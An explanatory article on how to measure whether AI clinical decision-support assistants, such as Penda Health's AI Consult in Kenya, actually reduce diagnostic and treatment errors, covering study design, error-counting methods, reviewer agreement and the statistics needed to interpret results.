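# Measuring whether AI assistants reduce medical errors once they are in use

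## What it means for an AI assistant to reduce errors

An AI assistant in medicine is software that advises a clinician, who makes the final decision. It may suggest diagnoses, check a note for gaps or warn about a prescription. Older assistants followed fixed rules and helped only with the conditions those rules covered. Most newer assistants run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, so they can work from whatever the clinician types into the record.

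Hospitals and clinics adopt AI assistants largely in the hope of reducing mistakes. Diagnostic errors (diagnoses that are missed, wrong, late or not explained to the patient) remain a serious concern in every healthcare setting, according to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (Khan, Bradford and colleagues, 2025). It is harder to find out whether an assistant reduces these errors than whether its model passes medical exams, because many other things must go right before a correct answer prevents harm to a patient.

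### What the assistant does during a visit

Much of the evidence is about one tool, AI Consult, which Penda Health built into its electronic medical record. Penda is a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks clinicians' notes as they write them. The research team came from Penda and from OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. Each time the clinician finishes a key field, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medications, and moves on, the record system sends the notes so far to the model in the background. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern.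 Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but they can still follow all, some or none of the advice. In one case, a red alert helped a clinician spot and remove an antibiotic that the patient did not need.

An earlier version of AI Consult did nothing until the clinician clicked a button. The tool in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* listens and makes suggestions while the doctor is still questioning the patient. These design choices determine when clinicians get advice, and sometimes whether they get it.

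### The chain from an accurate model to an unharmed patient

An AI assistant prevents harm to a patient only if the model is right about that patient, the advice appears, the clinician reads it and changes a decision because of it, the change removes an error, and that error would have hurt the patient. The effect can shrink at each of these steps.

A model's accuracy depends on the information it receives. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 1,298 members of the public and three models that are now old. Given tidy written cases, the models identified the relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When members of the public described the problem in conversation, the figure fell below 34.5%. Clinicians give better histories than the public does, so the drop is probably smaller in a clinic, but a model there can still lack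 a symptom that nobody asked about and so nobody recorded.

An assistant can also make errors because it lacks local knowledge. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which Penda clinicians had used the click-a-button version. The model once interpreted "FGC", the clinic's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. Such errors occurred in only 3.4% of visits.

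**Advice shown.** Over the same three months of 2024, clinicians used the tool in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations. Running it automatically would cover the rest, but the advice must also arrive in time. Penda first tried calling the model when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. Korom and colleagues report that by then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take them back.

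**Advice read.** This link has the least data. A log can record that a pop-up opened and closed, but that doesn't show that anyone read the text.

In 917 of the 1,469 visits (62%), the clinician changed nothing after seeing the advice. In 362 visits, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan although the tool had offered helpful guidance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with the automatic version in a later randomized trial at the same clinics. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

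An AI assistant can both help clinicians avoid errors and introduce new ones. In the review of 1,469 visits, clinicians who used the advice removed or reduced an existing risk in 118. But the tool gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of the final notes reflected it, at least in part. Clinicians thus took up 58% of the harmful advice, while the tool mitigated only about 22% of the risks in their first notes. The comparison between these rates is shaky, because when the team audited the harmful cases that reviewers had rated as major, most turned out to be omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who "adopts" advice like that may simply have left the note alone.

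**Harm avoided.** Most errors do not harm patients. Reviewers found a safety concern in 547 of the first notes, but judged harm certain in only 42 and rated its likelihood low or nil in 294. Many patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician writes, so a tool could prevent many errors and barely change how many people stay ill. Similarly, in the randomized trial, expert reviewers rated the notes and treatment plans better with the tool, but the trial could not show that fewer patients had bad outcomes.

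Losses at each step in the chain compound. If advice appears in half of the visits that need it, and clinicians act on a quarter of that advice, then a model that is always right corrects one error in eight. The Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, and models have improved a great deal since. A better model gives more accurate advice, but it helps with the other steps only indirectly, mainly if clinicians come to trust it more.

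### Structure, process and outcome

People who study the quality of care had terms for this problem long before language models existed. The terms come from a 1966 paper by the physician Avedis Donabedian, which sorted the ways of judging care into three kinds and was reprinted as Donabedian (2005), *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*.

*Structure* is the setting and equipment, including buildings, staff, their qualifications and, here, the assistant itself. *Process* is the care clinicians give, including the questions they ask, the tests they order and whether their diagnosis and treatment are justified. *Outcome* is what happens to the patient, such as recovery, restored function or survival. In the chain above, buying an accurate model changes structure. Reading the advice, changing the decision and avoiding an error are all process, and only the last link in the chain is an outcome.

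Donabedian concluded that outcomes remain, by and large, the "ultimate validators" of care, but also described their limits. Many things besides medical care affect whether a patient recovers, some outcomes take years to appear, and a bad result doesn't show where the care went wrong. Process measures are available sooner and assess directly whether clinicians practised well, but they depend on someone's view of good practice and usually on the written record. Donabedian noted that a reviewer who reads a chart may be rating the record and not the care. This is a greater concern with an AI assistant, which can prompt a clinician to write a fuller note without changing anything for the patient.

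### The comparison behind the question

An AI assistant reduces errors if the error rate with it is lower than the rate the same patients would have had without it. Each visit happens only once, so nobody can observe both rates, and every study has to find a substitute for the one it cannot observe.

Visits in which clinicians chose not to use the tool are a poor comparison group. In their review of the 1,469 visits, Agweyu and colleagues point out that clinicians may have turned to the tool for harder cases, which produce more errors with or without software. The tool would then look worse than it is. It could also look better than it is, if the most careful clinicians used it most. Both are examples of *confounding*, in which a difference between the groups other than the tool affects the result. Comparing the note before and after the advice within a single visit avoids some confounding,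 since the patient and the clinician stay the same. But the first draft can't show whether the clinician would have corrected the note unprompted a minute later.

*Randomization* deals with confounding by letting chance decide who gets the tool. The groups can still differ, but neither is systematically more likely to get the hard cases or the careful clinicians, and the same is true of differences that nobody thought to measure. The Kenyan trial randomized 103 clinical officers instead of individual patients, because a clinician who uses the tool with one patient applies what they learned from it to the next, even without the tool. Korom and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of learning. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over their study.

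### Relative and absolute reductions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial randomly assigns 1,000 visits to use the assistant and 1,000 to go without it. Reviewers find an error in 160 of the visits with the assistant and 200 of those without it, and serious harm in 16 and 20, respectively.

| | Without tool | With tool | Relative risk reduction | Absolute risk reduction | Number needed to treat | 95% confidence interval for the absolute reduction |
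|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 20% | 16% | 20% | 4 points | 25 | 0.6 to 7.4 points |
| Serious harm | 2% | 1.6% | 20% | 0.4 points | 250 | −0.8 to 1.6 points |

The *absolute risk reduction* is the difference between the two rates. The *relative risk reduction* divides that difference by the rate without the tool, so 4 ÷ 20 gives 20%. The *number needed to treat* is 1 divided by the absolute reduction, so 1 ÷ 0.04 gives 25 visits with the tool for each error avoided. Both rows could be reported as "20% fewer", but preventing one serious harm takes ten times as many visits as avoiding one error.

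A *confidence interval* expresses how far chance could have moved the result. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For any error, the calculation is

$$0.04 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20\times 0.80}{1000}+\frac{0.16\times 0.84}{1000}}$$

which runs from 0.006 to 0.074. All of that range is above zero, so the data favour a real reduction, though perhaps a tiny one. For serious harm the interval includes zero, and 2,000 visits can't settle whether the tool helps or hurts. (The formula treats visits as independent. Patients of the same clinician resemble each other, so a trial that randomizes clinicians will usually have a wider interval.)

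Korom and colleagues report 16% fewer diagnostic errors, with a number needed to treat of 18.1, and 13% fewer treatment errors, with a number needed to treat of 13.9. The smaller relative reduction prevents more errors per visit because treatment errors were more common without the tool. The figures imply error rates without it of roughly 35% for diagnosis and 55% for treatment. Physicians found these errors in the notes, so 18.1 is the number of visits needed to prevent one diagnostic error, not to prevent harm to one patient.

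The randomized trial measured patient outcomes. It counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety event. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Odds and risk are nearly the same for events this rare, so the interval is compatible with anything from about a 45% reduction in risk to an 8% increase, including no difference.

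### How a tool can add errors while removing others

An assistant can also lower the overall error rate while introducing new errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an assistant's answer with its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. That is a clear improvement on a test, but its value in a clinic would depend on which errors were corrected and which were introduced, since 23 new mistakes about melanoma could outweigh 110 corrections about mild rashes.

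*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation research and describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

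Training may not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who could consult correct ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. Consulting the model was optional, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's summary, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Every physician had access to a model, so the trial measures the effect of wrong advice relative to correct advice, not whether the physicians would have done better with no assistant. How much automation bias hurts in practice also depends on how often the tool is wrong, and the planted errors were frequent, appearing in half of the cases here and in 12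 of the last 40 mammograms in the radiology experiment.

How wrong advice looks matters as well as how often it occurs. In the dermatology study, physicians who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice gave up their answer 65% of the time if they thought a citation supported the advice, and 8% of the time if they didn't. Citations are meant to help doctors check the tool, but here they sometimes led doctors to accept its mistakes.

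*Alert fatigue* is the opposite problem, in which clinicians stop responding to advice, even when it is right. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes one definition, "declining physician responsiveness to a particular type of alert" with repeated exposure, and finds that prescribers override more than 90% of drug-allergy warnings in current systems. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) calls the concept poorly defined and separates two possible causes: having too much work and information to process, and growing numb to the same message. Cutting repeat alerts helps with numbness but may do little for an overloaded clinician.

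Clinicians may also override alerts for reasons other than fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that the alert may be a duplicate, or the clinician may have a good reason to ignore it. In Penda's testing, red alerts fired for gaps in the patient's history that no busy clinic would have filled, so Penda had to set a more lenient threshold. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also leads clinicians to click past the warnings.

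Loss of skill is slower and harder to see. A clinician who relies on the assistant may get worse at working without it, and so make more errors when the software is down or wrong. The fall in red alerts at Penda is evidence of the opposite if clinicians were learning from the tool, as Korom and colleagues interpret it. But the clinicians could also have learned what to type to avoid a red alert. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the same clinicians with the tool switched off.

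## How diagnostic errors are counted

Finding out whether an assistant removes more errors than it adds requires counting errors, and researchers have no agreed way to count them. They disagree about what an error is and where to look for one. Even the same set of records can give an error rate of 2% or 10%, depending on how reviewers settle their disagreements.

### What counts as an error

The most influential definition comes from the US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by an expert committee. It defines a diagnostic error as a failure to establish an "accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem(s)" or to communicate that explanation to the patient. This applies regardless of fault, so if several careful doctors miss a rare disease because it looks like a common one, that is still an error. A doctor who makes the right diagnosis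 but never tells the patient has also made an error.

Hardeep Singh, a patient-safety researcher in Houston, uses a narrower test. He counts an error only where there was a *missed opportunity*, meaning that the evidence available at the time was enough to make the correct diagnosis, or to make it earlier. The patient need not have been harmed. A rare disease that looked like something else is not counted, because nobody could reasonably have done better.

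The missed-opportunity definition suits studies of AI assistants because an assistant can't be expected to prevent an error that no one could have foreseen. Its weakness is that reviewers usually need to find the evidence in the record. If a clinician never asks about weight loss, the record won't mention it, and reviewers can miss the error.

The rate depends heavily on what is counted. The National Academies committee describes a Dutch team's study in which four internists read the records of 247 patients with shortness of breath. They found some failure of diagnostic reasoning in 66% of cases, a diagnostic error in 13.8% and harm to the patient in 11.3%. In 4% of cases they found an error without any failure of reasoning. A tool could therefore greatly reduce reasoning failures and make little difference to errors or harm.

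Another option is to compare the first diagnosis with a later one, though someone still has to judge which changes count as errors. Marcin, Werthmüller and colleagues did this in *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine* (2026) for 1,204 patients at four Swiss emergency departments, 14 days after the visit. The diagnosis had changed for about 22% of them. In 98 cases the later diagnosis was only more precise, in 65 the patient had developed a complication, and in 101, or 8.4% of all patients, raters judged the diagnoses to be discrepant. The team assumed that a diagnosis had not changed if there was no record of further care, so a patient who got worse and told nobody would count as correctly diagnosed.

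Neither of the main definitions covers *overdiagnosis*, the correct diagnosis of a disease that would never have troubled the patient. The National Academies committee kept it separate because doctors can almost never identify it in an individual. An AI assistant that recommends more tests could find more disease that would have been missed and also more harmless disease, but a count of diagnostic errors would reflect only the first.

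### Reading the record

Chart review, in which clinicians judge the quality of care from the written record, is the standard way to count missed opportunities. Reviewers often use the *revised Safer Dx instrument*. They read the record of the visit and what followed, then rate 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first 12 cover parts of the diagnostic process, such as the history, the examination and the tests. Khan and colleagues explain that reviewers use these ratings to inform the last one, their overall impression, rather than adding them up. Only the last rating determines whether the case counts as an error. Reviewers using the instrument consider the same parts of the diagnostic process, but the final rating is still their opinion.

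Studies also use different cutoffs for counting an error. One Swiss hospital study counted a score of 5 or more on the last item as an error and 2 or less as no error. It treated a 3 or 4 as unsure and sent those charts to a panel of senior doctors. A study of children's emergency departments in the US sent only charts scoring 4 to a second reviewer and counted a 3 or lower as no error.

The best example from primary care is Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021), *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*. The team drew 100 random adult consultations from each of 21 general practices in England. Two trained general practitioners (GPs) independently read each record, from at least three months before the consultation to at least nine months after, guided by questions from an earlier version of Safer Dx. If either GP thought there was a missed opportunity,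 the two discussed the case but did not have to agree. In the end, they agreed on a possible, likely or certain missed opportunity in 89 of 2,057 consultations, or 4.3% (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 5.2%), and rated the avoidable harm as moderate or severe in 37% of the 89.

Before the discussions, the first reviewer flagged 6.6% of consultations and the second 5.1%, but they mostly flagged different ones. Both flagged only 35 of the 207 consultations that at least one of them flagged. The error rate was therefore 1.7% if both reviewers had to flag a consultation independently, 4.3% after discussion, and 10% if one reviewer's opinion was enough. Agreement on which consultations contained a missed opportunity fell from 19.8% in the first half of the sessions to 13.2% in the second, so practice didn't obviously help, although the numbers were small.

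The error rate also depends on which consultations are counted. In roughly half of them, reviewers found no new diagnosis, so there was none to get wrong. Counting only consultations with a new diagnosis would put the rate at about 8%.

Diagnostic error rates tend to be higher in hospitals than in general practice. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, studied adults admitted to internal medicine at five Swiss hospitals in 2022. Two internists reviewed records in random order with the revised Safer Dx instrument, stopping once they had found at least 50 patients with an error. Of the 347 patients reviewed, 52 (15%, 95% confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%) had a diagnostic error, and reviewers judged that the error had harmed 43 of them. The rate is higher than in English general practice partly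 because a hospital stay involves many more decisions than one consultation and the patients are sicker.

Marx and colleagues report two measures of agreement that seem to contradict each other. The usual measure is *kappa*, which is 0 if two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the raters agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. The Swiss internists agreed on 86.2% of charts, but kappa was only 0.43. Most charts contain no error, so two reviewers who mark nearly every chart as error-free will often agree by chance. The kappa of 0.43 implies a chance agreement of about 76%, so the reviewers agreed about 10 percentage points more often than chance, out of a possible 24. A second measure, Gwet's AC1, uses an estimate of chance agreement that doesn't rise so steeply when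 errors are rare, and it was 0.84.

The lower figure is more informative for judging an AI assistant, because what matters is whether reviewers can pick out the charts with errors. Both internists found an error in 18 charts, and they disagreed on 48. After discussion with senior colleagues, 32 of those 48 were counted as errors, so most of the study's errors came from charts the internists had first disagreed on. The English GPs' kappa was 0.63, but it also counted agreement that a consultation had no new diagnosis.

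Accuracy is harder to test than agreement because it needs a right answer to compare with. In *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors*, Al-Mutairi, Meyer and colleagues (2016) used 389 primary care records from an American veterans' facility. Earlier reviewers had found errors in 129. A physician who didn't know which records those were read all 389 with the original 12-item instrument. The physician caught 71% of the errors and correctly found no error in 90% of the other records.

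I would be cautious about those two percentages, because they were measured against the opinion of earlier reviewers. A second physician who rated 30 of the records agreed with the first physician in 83% of cases and with the earlier reviewers in 73%. Errors were also far more common in the sample than in an ordinary clinic. If 5% of visits contained an error, a reviewer with the same accuracy who read 1,000 records would catch about 36 of the 50 errors and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 visits without errors. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged visits would be false alarms.

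Reviewers also know the patient's outcome, which can make the right diagnosis look more obvious than it was. Madden, Lydon and colleagues (2018), in *Potential value of patient record review to assess and improve patient safety*, list this hindsight bias and the dependence on complete notes as common criticisms of record review. They collected 15 studies of record review in general practice, which found between 2.3 and 26.5 safety incidents of all types per 100 records. Only six of the studies included any information on how well the reviewers agreed.

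### Searching for warning signs

Reading random charts wastes a lot of expert time, since most contain no error. A *trigger tool* searches the electronic record for events that often follow a mistake, such as an unplanned return visit, so reviewers can concentrate on the charts that contain them.

In *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*, Mahajan, White and colleagues (2025) ran three triggers on the 2019 records of five American children's emergency departments. The triggers flagged children who came back within 10 days and were admitted, who moved to intensive care within 24 hours of admission, or who died within 24 hours. Reviewers screened 2,937 flagged records and dismissed 95% as very unlikely to involve an error, for example because a cold had developed into bronchiolitis. They read the other 151 closely with the revised Safer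 Dx instrument and found a missed opportunity in 76.

Missed opportunities make up 2.6% of the flagged records, but this is not the departments' error rate. The five sites together had about 388,000 visits a year, and the triggers flagged only around 2% of them. Nobody reviewed the rest. If the rates in the reviewed records held for every flagged record, the flagged records would contain about 245 missed opportunities, or fewer than one in 1,000 visits. This is a minimum because it leaves out children who got better despite a wrong diagnosis, and it may leave out those whose parents took them to a different hospital the second time.

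Trigger tools are good for finding cases to learn from, but they are riskier for judging an AI assistant, because the assistant can change how often the triggers occur without changing the number of errors. For example, if it reminds clinicians to tell parents to come back when a fever lasts, return visits would go up, and admissions might too, even if care had become safer.

Software can also screen for possible errors by comparing diagnosis codes. Marcin and colleagues counted the steps between the first and later diagnosis on the tree of the International Classification of Diseases. A cut-off of two steps caught all 101 discrepancies that human raters had found and wrongly flagged 162 other cases. A cut-off of five steps caught 90% of the discrepancies and correctly left 90% of the other cases unflagged. A discrepancy in codes doesn't establish an error, so the chart still needs review.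 In an earlier review of patients from the same trial, physicians found a missed diagnostic opportunity in 54% of those whose risk score was positive (because of a changed diagnosis, a return visit, unexpected care or death) and in 4% of the others.

### Pairing a symptom with a later disease

Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error, or SPADE, searches large sets of billing or hospital data for suspicious sequences of visits, without using reviewers. *The data of diagnostic error* (Dhaliwal and Shojania, 2018) explains the method with dizziness and stroke. The *look-back* step counts how many people admitted with a stroke had come in with dizziness during the previous 30 days. The *look-forward* step counts how many people sent home with a harmless cause of dizziness were diagnosed with a stroke within 30 days. If the link holds in both directions, analysts treat each such pair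 of visits as a harmful misdiagnosis.

SPADE is cheap and can track a hospital over time, but it needs two separate visits, so it misses a wrong diagnosis that doctors make at admission and correct three days later on the same ward. It also needs a close link between one symptom and one disease that soon gets worse, which rules out most primary care cases. Because it looks only for serious disease that was diagnosed late, it can't detect when patients are treated for a disease they don't have.

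Some return visits have nothing to do with a missed diagnosis, so analysts need to subtract them. Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, used a similar look-back method on 302,837 hospital admissions of Americans aged 65 and over, for ten dangerous conditions including stroke, heart attack and spinal abscess. An emergency department had seen and discharged 4.5% of these patients in the previous nine days. Among comparable people on randomly chosen dates, 1.2% had made such a visit in the previous nine days. Subtracting this baseline gives an estimated error rate of 3.2% after rounding. The estimate rose to 4.0% with a 14-day window and 5.3% with a 30-day window, and no window is clearly the right one.

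The same data show why comparing patients can give a misleading estimate of an error's effect. Patients with a bleed inside the skull who had recently been sent home were less likely to die within 30 days than those whom doctors admitted straight away (31.5% against 37.5%). Being sent home presumably did not help them. More likely, the worst bleeds are obvious, so the ones doctors miss are milder.

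### Autopsies, lawsuits and reports

An autopsy can come closest to showing what the patient really had. A pathologist establishes the cause of death and any other disease, and researchers compare the findings with the diagnosis in the record. The National Academies committee cites a review in which about 10% of autopsies revealed a diagnostic error that might have affected whether the patient lived. But doctors and families tend to ask for an autopsy when the diagnosis was in doubt, so the figure overstates the error rate among deaths in general. Autopsies are also rare: in 1994, the last year with national American data, pathologists performed them for fewer than 6% of deaths outside forensic cases. They would provide almost no evidence about an assistant in a primary care clinic, where few patients die.

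Malpractice claims record errors that were serious enough for someone to sue over. Insurers keep detailed files on them, which help in working out what went wrong, but the claims are nearly useless for counting errors. By one estimate the committee cites, patients file a claim after 3.6% of negligent injuries and 3.2% of injuries without negligence, so whether a patient sues depends little on whether the care was negligent. Diagnostic claims are settled an average of five years after the incident, and by then the hospital would probably have replaced the version of the AI assistant involved.

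Hospitals also ask staff to report mistakes. *Diagnostic error in the emergency department* draws on a database of 13 million safety reports from England and Wales. Of the 5,412 reports that staff filed as diagnostic errors in emergency departments from 2013 to 2015, only 42% met the researchers' definition. Most of these errors were delays, and nearly half concerned fractures. Fractures are probably overrepresented because a radiologist often checks the X-ray later and finds the mistake. Khan and colleagues add that doctors don't always know about their own errors and are reluctant to report what colleagues may see as a lack of skill. An AI assistant could easily raise the number of reports just by pointing out mistakes that staff would not have noticed.

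Patients can report whether anyone explained the diagnosis to them, which charts usually leave out even though it is half of the National Academies definition of diagnostic error. They can also report that they never got better. But many patients don't answer surveys, and patients and clinicians may disagree about what an error is.

### Actors as patients

Researchers can count diagnostic errors without using medical records by sending actors to the clinic. They train a healthy person to describe a fixed set of symptoms, and the actor books in like any other patient, without the clinician knowing who the actor is. Afterwards the actor writes down which questions the clinician asked and failed to ask, and what the clinician examined, diagnosed and prescribed. Researchers choose the case, so they know the right diagnosis in advance. Every clinician sees the same case, so researchers don't have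 to account for some having harder patients.

These strengths make the method attractive for testing an AI assistant, because better notes alone don't improve the tool's results. An actor can describe chest pain but can't produce an abnormal blood test, a lump or a fever, and since the actor isn't ill, the visit has no health outcome. The method usually covers only a first visit, while many real diagnoses take several. Each visit also takes clinic time from real patients, which limits how many visits a study can include. Clinicians may recognise the actor, particularly if they agreed to the study in advance.

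### The dispute over American estimates

The National Academies committee looked for a national error rate and decided that the research couldn't support one. It concluded instead that most people will experience at least one diagnostic error in their lifetime.

The best-known estimate is that about 5% of American adults, or 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. Singh and colleagues reached it by combining three earlier studies. One used triggers to detect unplanned hospital admissions and return visits after primary care, another looked for abnormal bowel cancer findings that nobody had followed up, and the third examined consecutive cases of lung cancer. Two of the three studies each covered only one cancer, so extending the result to all adults was a big step. Singh's group suggested that about half of the errors could be harmful. A decade later,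 Lin and colleagues described nearly half as "causing serious harm", which is a much stronger claim.

The most disputed estimates are for emergency care. In December 2022, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality estimated that nearly one in 18 emergency patients receives a wrong, late or missed diagnosis, leading to 370,000 serious harms a year, including 250,000 deaths. ACEP Now's *an incorrect report on emergency department diagnostic errors* (2023) objects that the error rate came from three small studies with 1,758 patients in all. None of the studies took place in the United States. ACEP Now is the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, so it has an interest in the dispute, but its arithmetic appears sound.

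The estimate of deaths is based on even less evidence. According to ACEP Now, it comes from one Canadian study in which a single patient died after a missed aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. One death at a rate of 0.2% implies about 500 patients. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would have run from 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year, but the reviewers gave a "plausible range" of roughly half to double their estimate. In a joint letter, published as AAEM's *AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, emergency physicians' organisations called the conclusions misleading and objected to the tone.

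According to Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, the reviewers replied that two other studies supported a death rate of 0.2% to 0.3%. They also calculated that their estimate would attribute 6.7% of emergency-related deaths to misdiagnosis, within the 5.2% to 13% found in autopsy studies. The autopsy comparison is weaker if those autopsies, like most, included a disproportionate share of patients whose diagnosis was in doubt. A prominent critic said she had already addressed the other studies and stood by her objections.

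The 3.2% from Lin and colleagues is not directly comparable with the review's one in 18, although they present it as generally lower than the review's estimates. Their figure is a share of admissions for ten serious diseases, while the review's is a share of all emergency visits. Stroke allows a fairer comparison, at least with older work. An earlier look-back study of the 30 days before admission, cited by the National Academies, put potentially missed strokes at 12.7%. Lin and colleagues found 9.7% over the same window, and 5.7% after subtracting unrelated visits.

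An overall error rate of around 5% seems believable to me, since different methods give similar results. I am less confident in the estimate of 250,000 deaths. A hospital can test whether its AI assistant works without either number by comparing its own visits with and without the tool, as long as its method of counting errors makes the same mistakes in both groups.

### What reviewers' mistakes do to a comparison

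Suppose that reviewers catch 70% of the visits that contain an error and wrongly flag 20% of the sound ones. If $p$ is the true error rate, the rate they report is

$$\text{observed rate} = 0.70\,p + 0.20\,(1-p)$$

If the true error rate is 30%, they report 21% + 14% = 35%. The table adds two hypothetical AI assistants, one that prevents errors and one that only makes clinicians write fuller notes.

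| | True error rate | Errors caught | Sound visits wrongly flagged | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 30% | 70% | 20% | 35% |
| Assistant that prevents errors | 25% | 70% | 20% | 32.5% |
| Assistant that only improves notes | 30% | 70% | 15% | 31.5% |

The first assistant cuts the error rate from 30% to 25%, a relative reduction of 17%, but the study reports a fall from 35% to 32.5%, a reduction of only 7%. Reviewers' mistakes have halved the absolute difference, from 5 percentage points to 2.5, so the number needed to treat appears to be 40 instead of 20. In general, such mistakes multiply the difference by the share of errors caught minus the share of sound visits wrongly flagged, here 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the study would need about 1,250 visits per group with perfect reviewers and about 5,600 with these reviewers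 by the usual formula, even if all visits are independent.

This problem is worse when errors are rare, because most flags then fall on visits without an error. With the sensitivity (71%) and specificity (90%) that Al-Mutairi and colleagues measured, an assistant that reduced the true error rate from 5% to 4% would reduce the observed rate from 13.1% to 12.4%. A real reduction of 20% would appear as a reduction of less than 5%.

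The second assistant is more worrying. It prevents no errors, but its fuller notes help reviewers recognize sound decisions, so they wrongly flag 15% of visits without an error instead of 20%. The observed rate falls from 35% to 31.5%, an apparent reduction of 10%. In this example, an assistant that only improves the notes appears to reduce errors more than one that prevents a sixth of them.

Randomization doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant itself causes the difference in the notes. Blinding reviewers to each visit's group doesn't solve it either, because they still read the better note. This concern applies to the 16% reduction in diagnostic errors that Korom and colleagues reported for AI Consult, which was also based on the notes.

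Fuller notes might also bias the error rate upward by exposing real errors that a thin note would have hidden. If reviewers caught 80% of errors instead of 70%, and nothing else changed, the observed rate would rise from 35% to 38% and a harmless assistant would seem to cause errors. Nobody can tell from the notes alone which effect is larger.

A tempting fix is to turn the formula around and recover the true rate from the observed one:

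$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} - 0.20}{0.70 - 0.20}$$

This correction works for the assistant that prevents errors, where (0.325 − 0.20) ÷ 0.50 gives the correct error rate of 25%. For the assistant that only improves notes, it gives an error rate of 23%, and the false reduction grows from 10% to 23%. The correction is only safe if someone has measured the reviewers' accuracy separately in each group. To do that, researchers can check a sample of visits from both groups against something other than the clinician's note, such as the findings of a second clinician who examines the same patient on the spot, as researchers in Nigeria did.

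## Tests on written cases and stored records

Errors are easier to count in written cases than in real notes because the person who writes the case already knows the answer. Written cases also cost little and put no patient at risk, which helps explain why they dominate the research. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine from January 2022 to September 2025. More than three-quarters used simulated scenarios or exam-style questions, and only 19 were prospective randomized trials with real patient data.

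In the simplest test, researchers give a written case to the model alone and grade its answer. To learn how the model affects clinicians' answers, they give the case to clinicians and randomly choose which of them may consult the model. They can also run the model on the stored records of real patients whose diagnoses later became clear.

### The model alone

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on several sets of cases. The hardest were 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an expert works through a real patient's puzzling illness. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases, and its top choice was correct in 52%.

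The journal had published these cases, so the model's training data could have included some of the answers. The model's accuracy was 79.8% on cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones. This difference is not clear evidence of memorization, but judging by the percentages, there were only 34 later cases, too few to rule out a modest effect.

How much o1-preview outperforms doctors depends on what graders measure. On 20 teaching cases, each in four stages, it earned a perfect score for written reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, while senior physicians did so in 28 of 80. On the same cases, its initial list of diagnoses did not include a significantly larger share of the dangerous, "cannot-miss" ones than the physicians' lists did. For a tool meant to prevent harm, catching these diagnoses matters more than writing thorough explanations.

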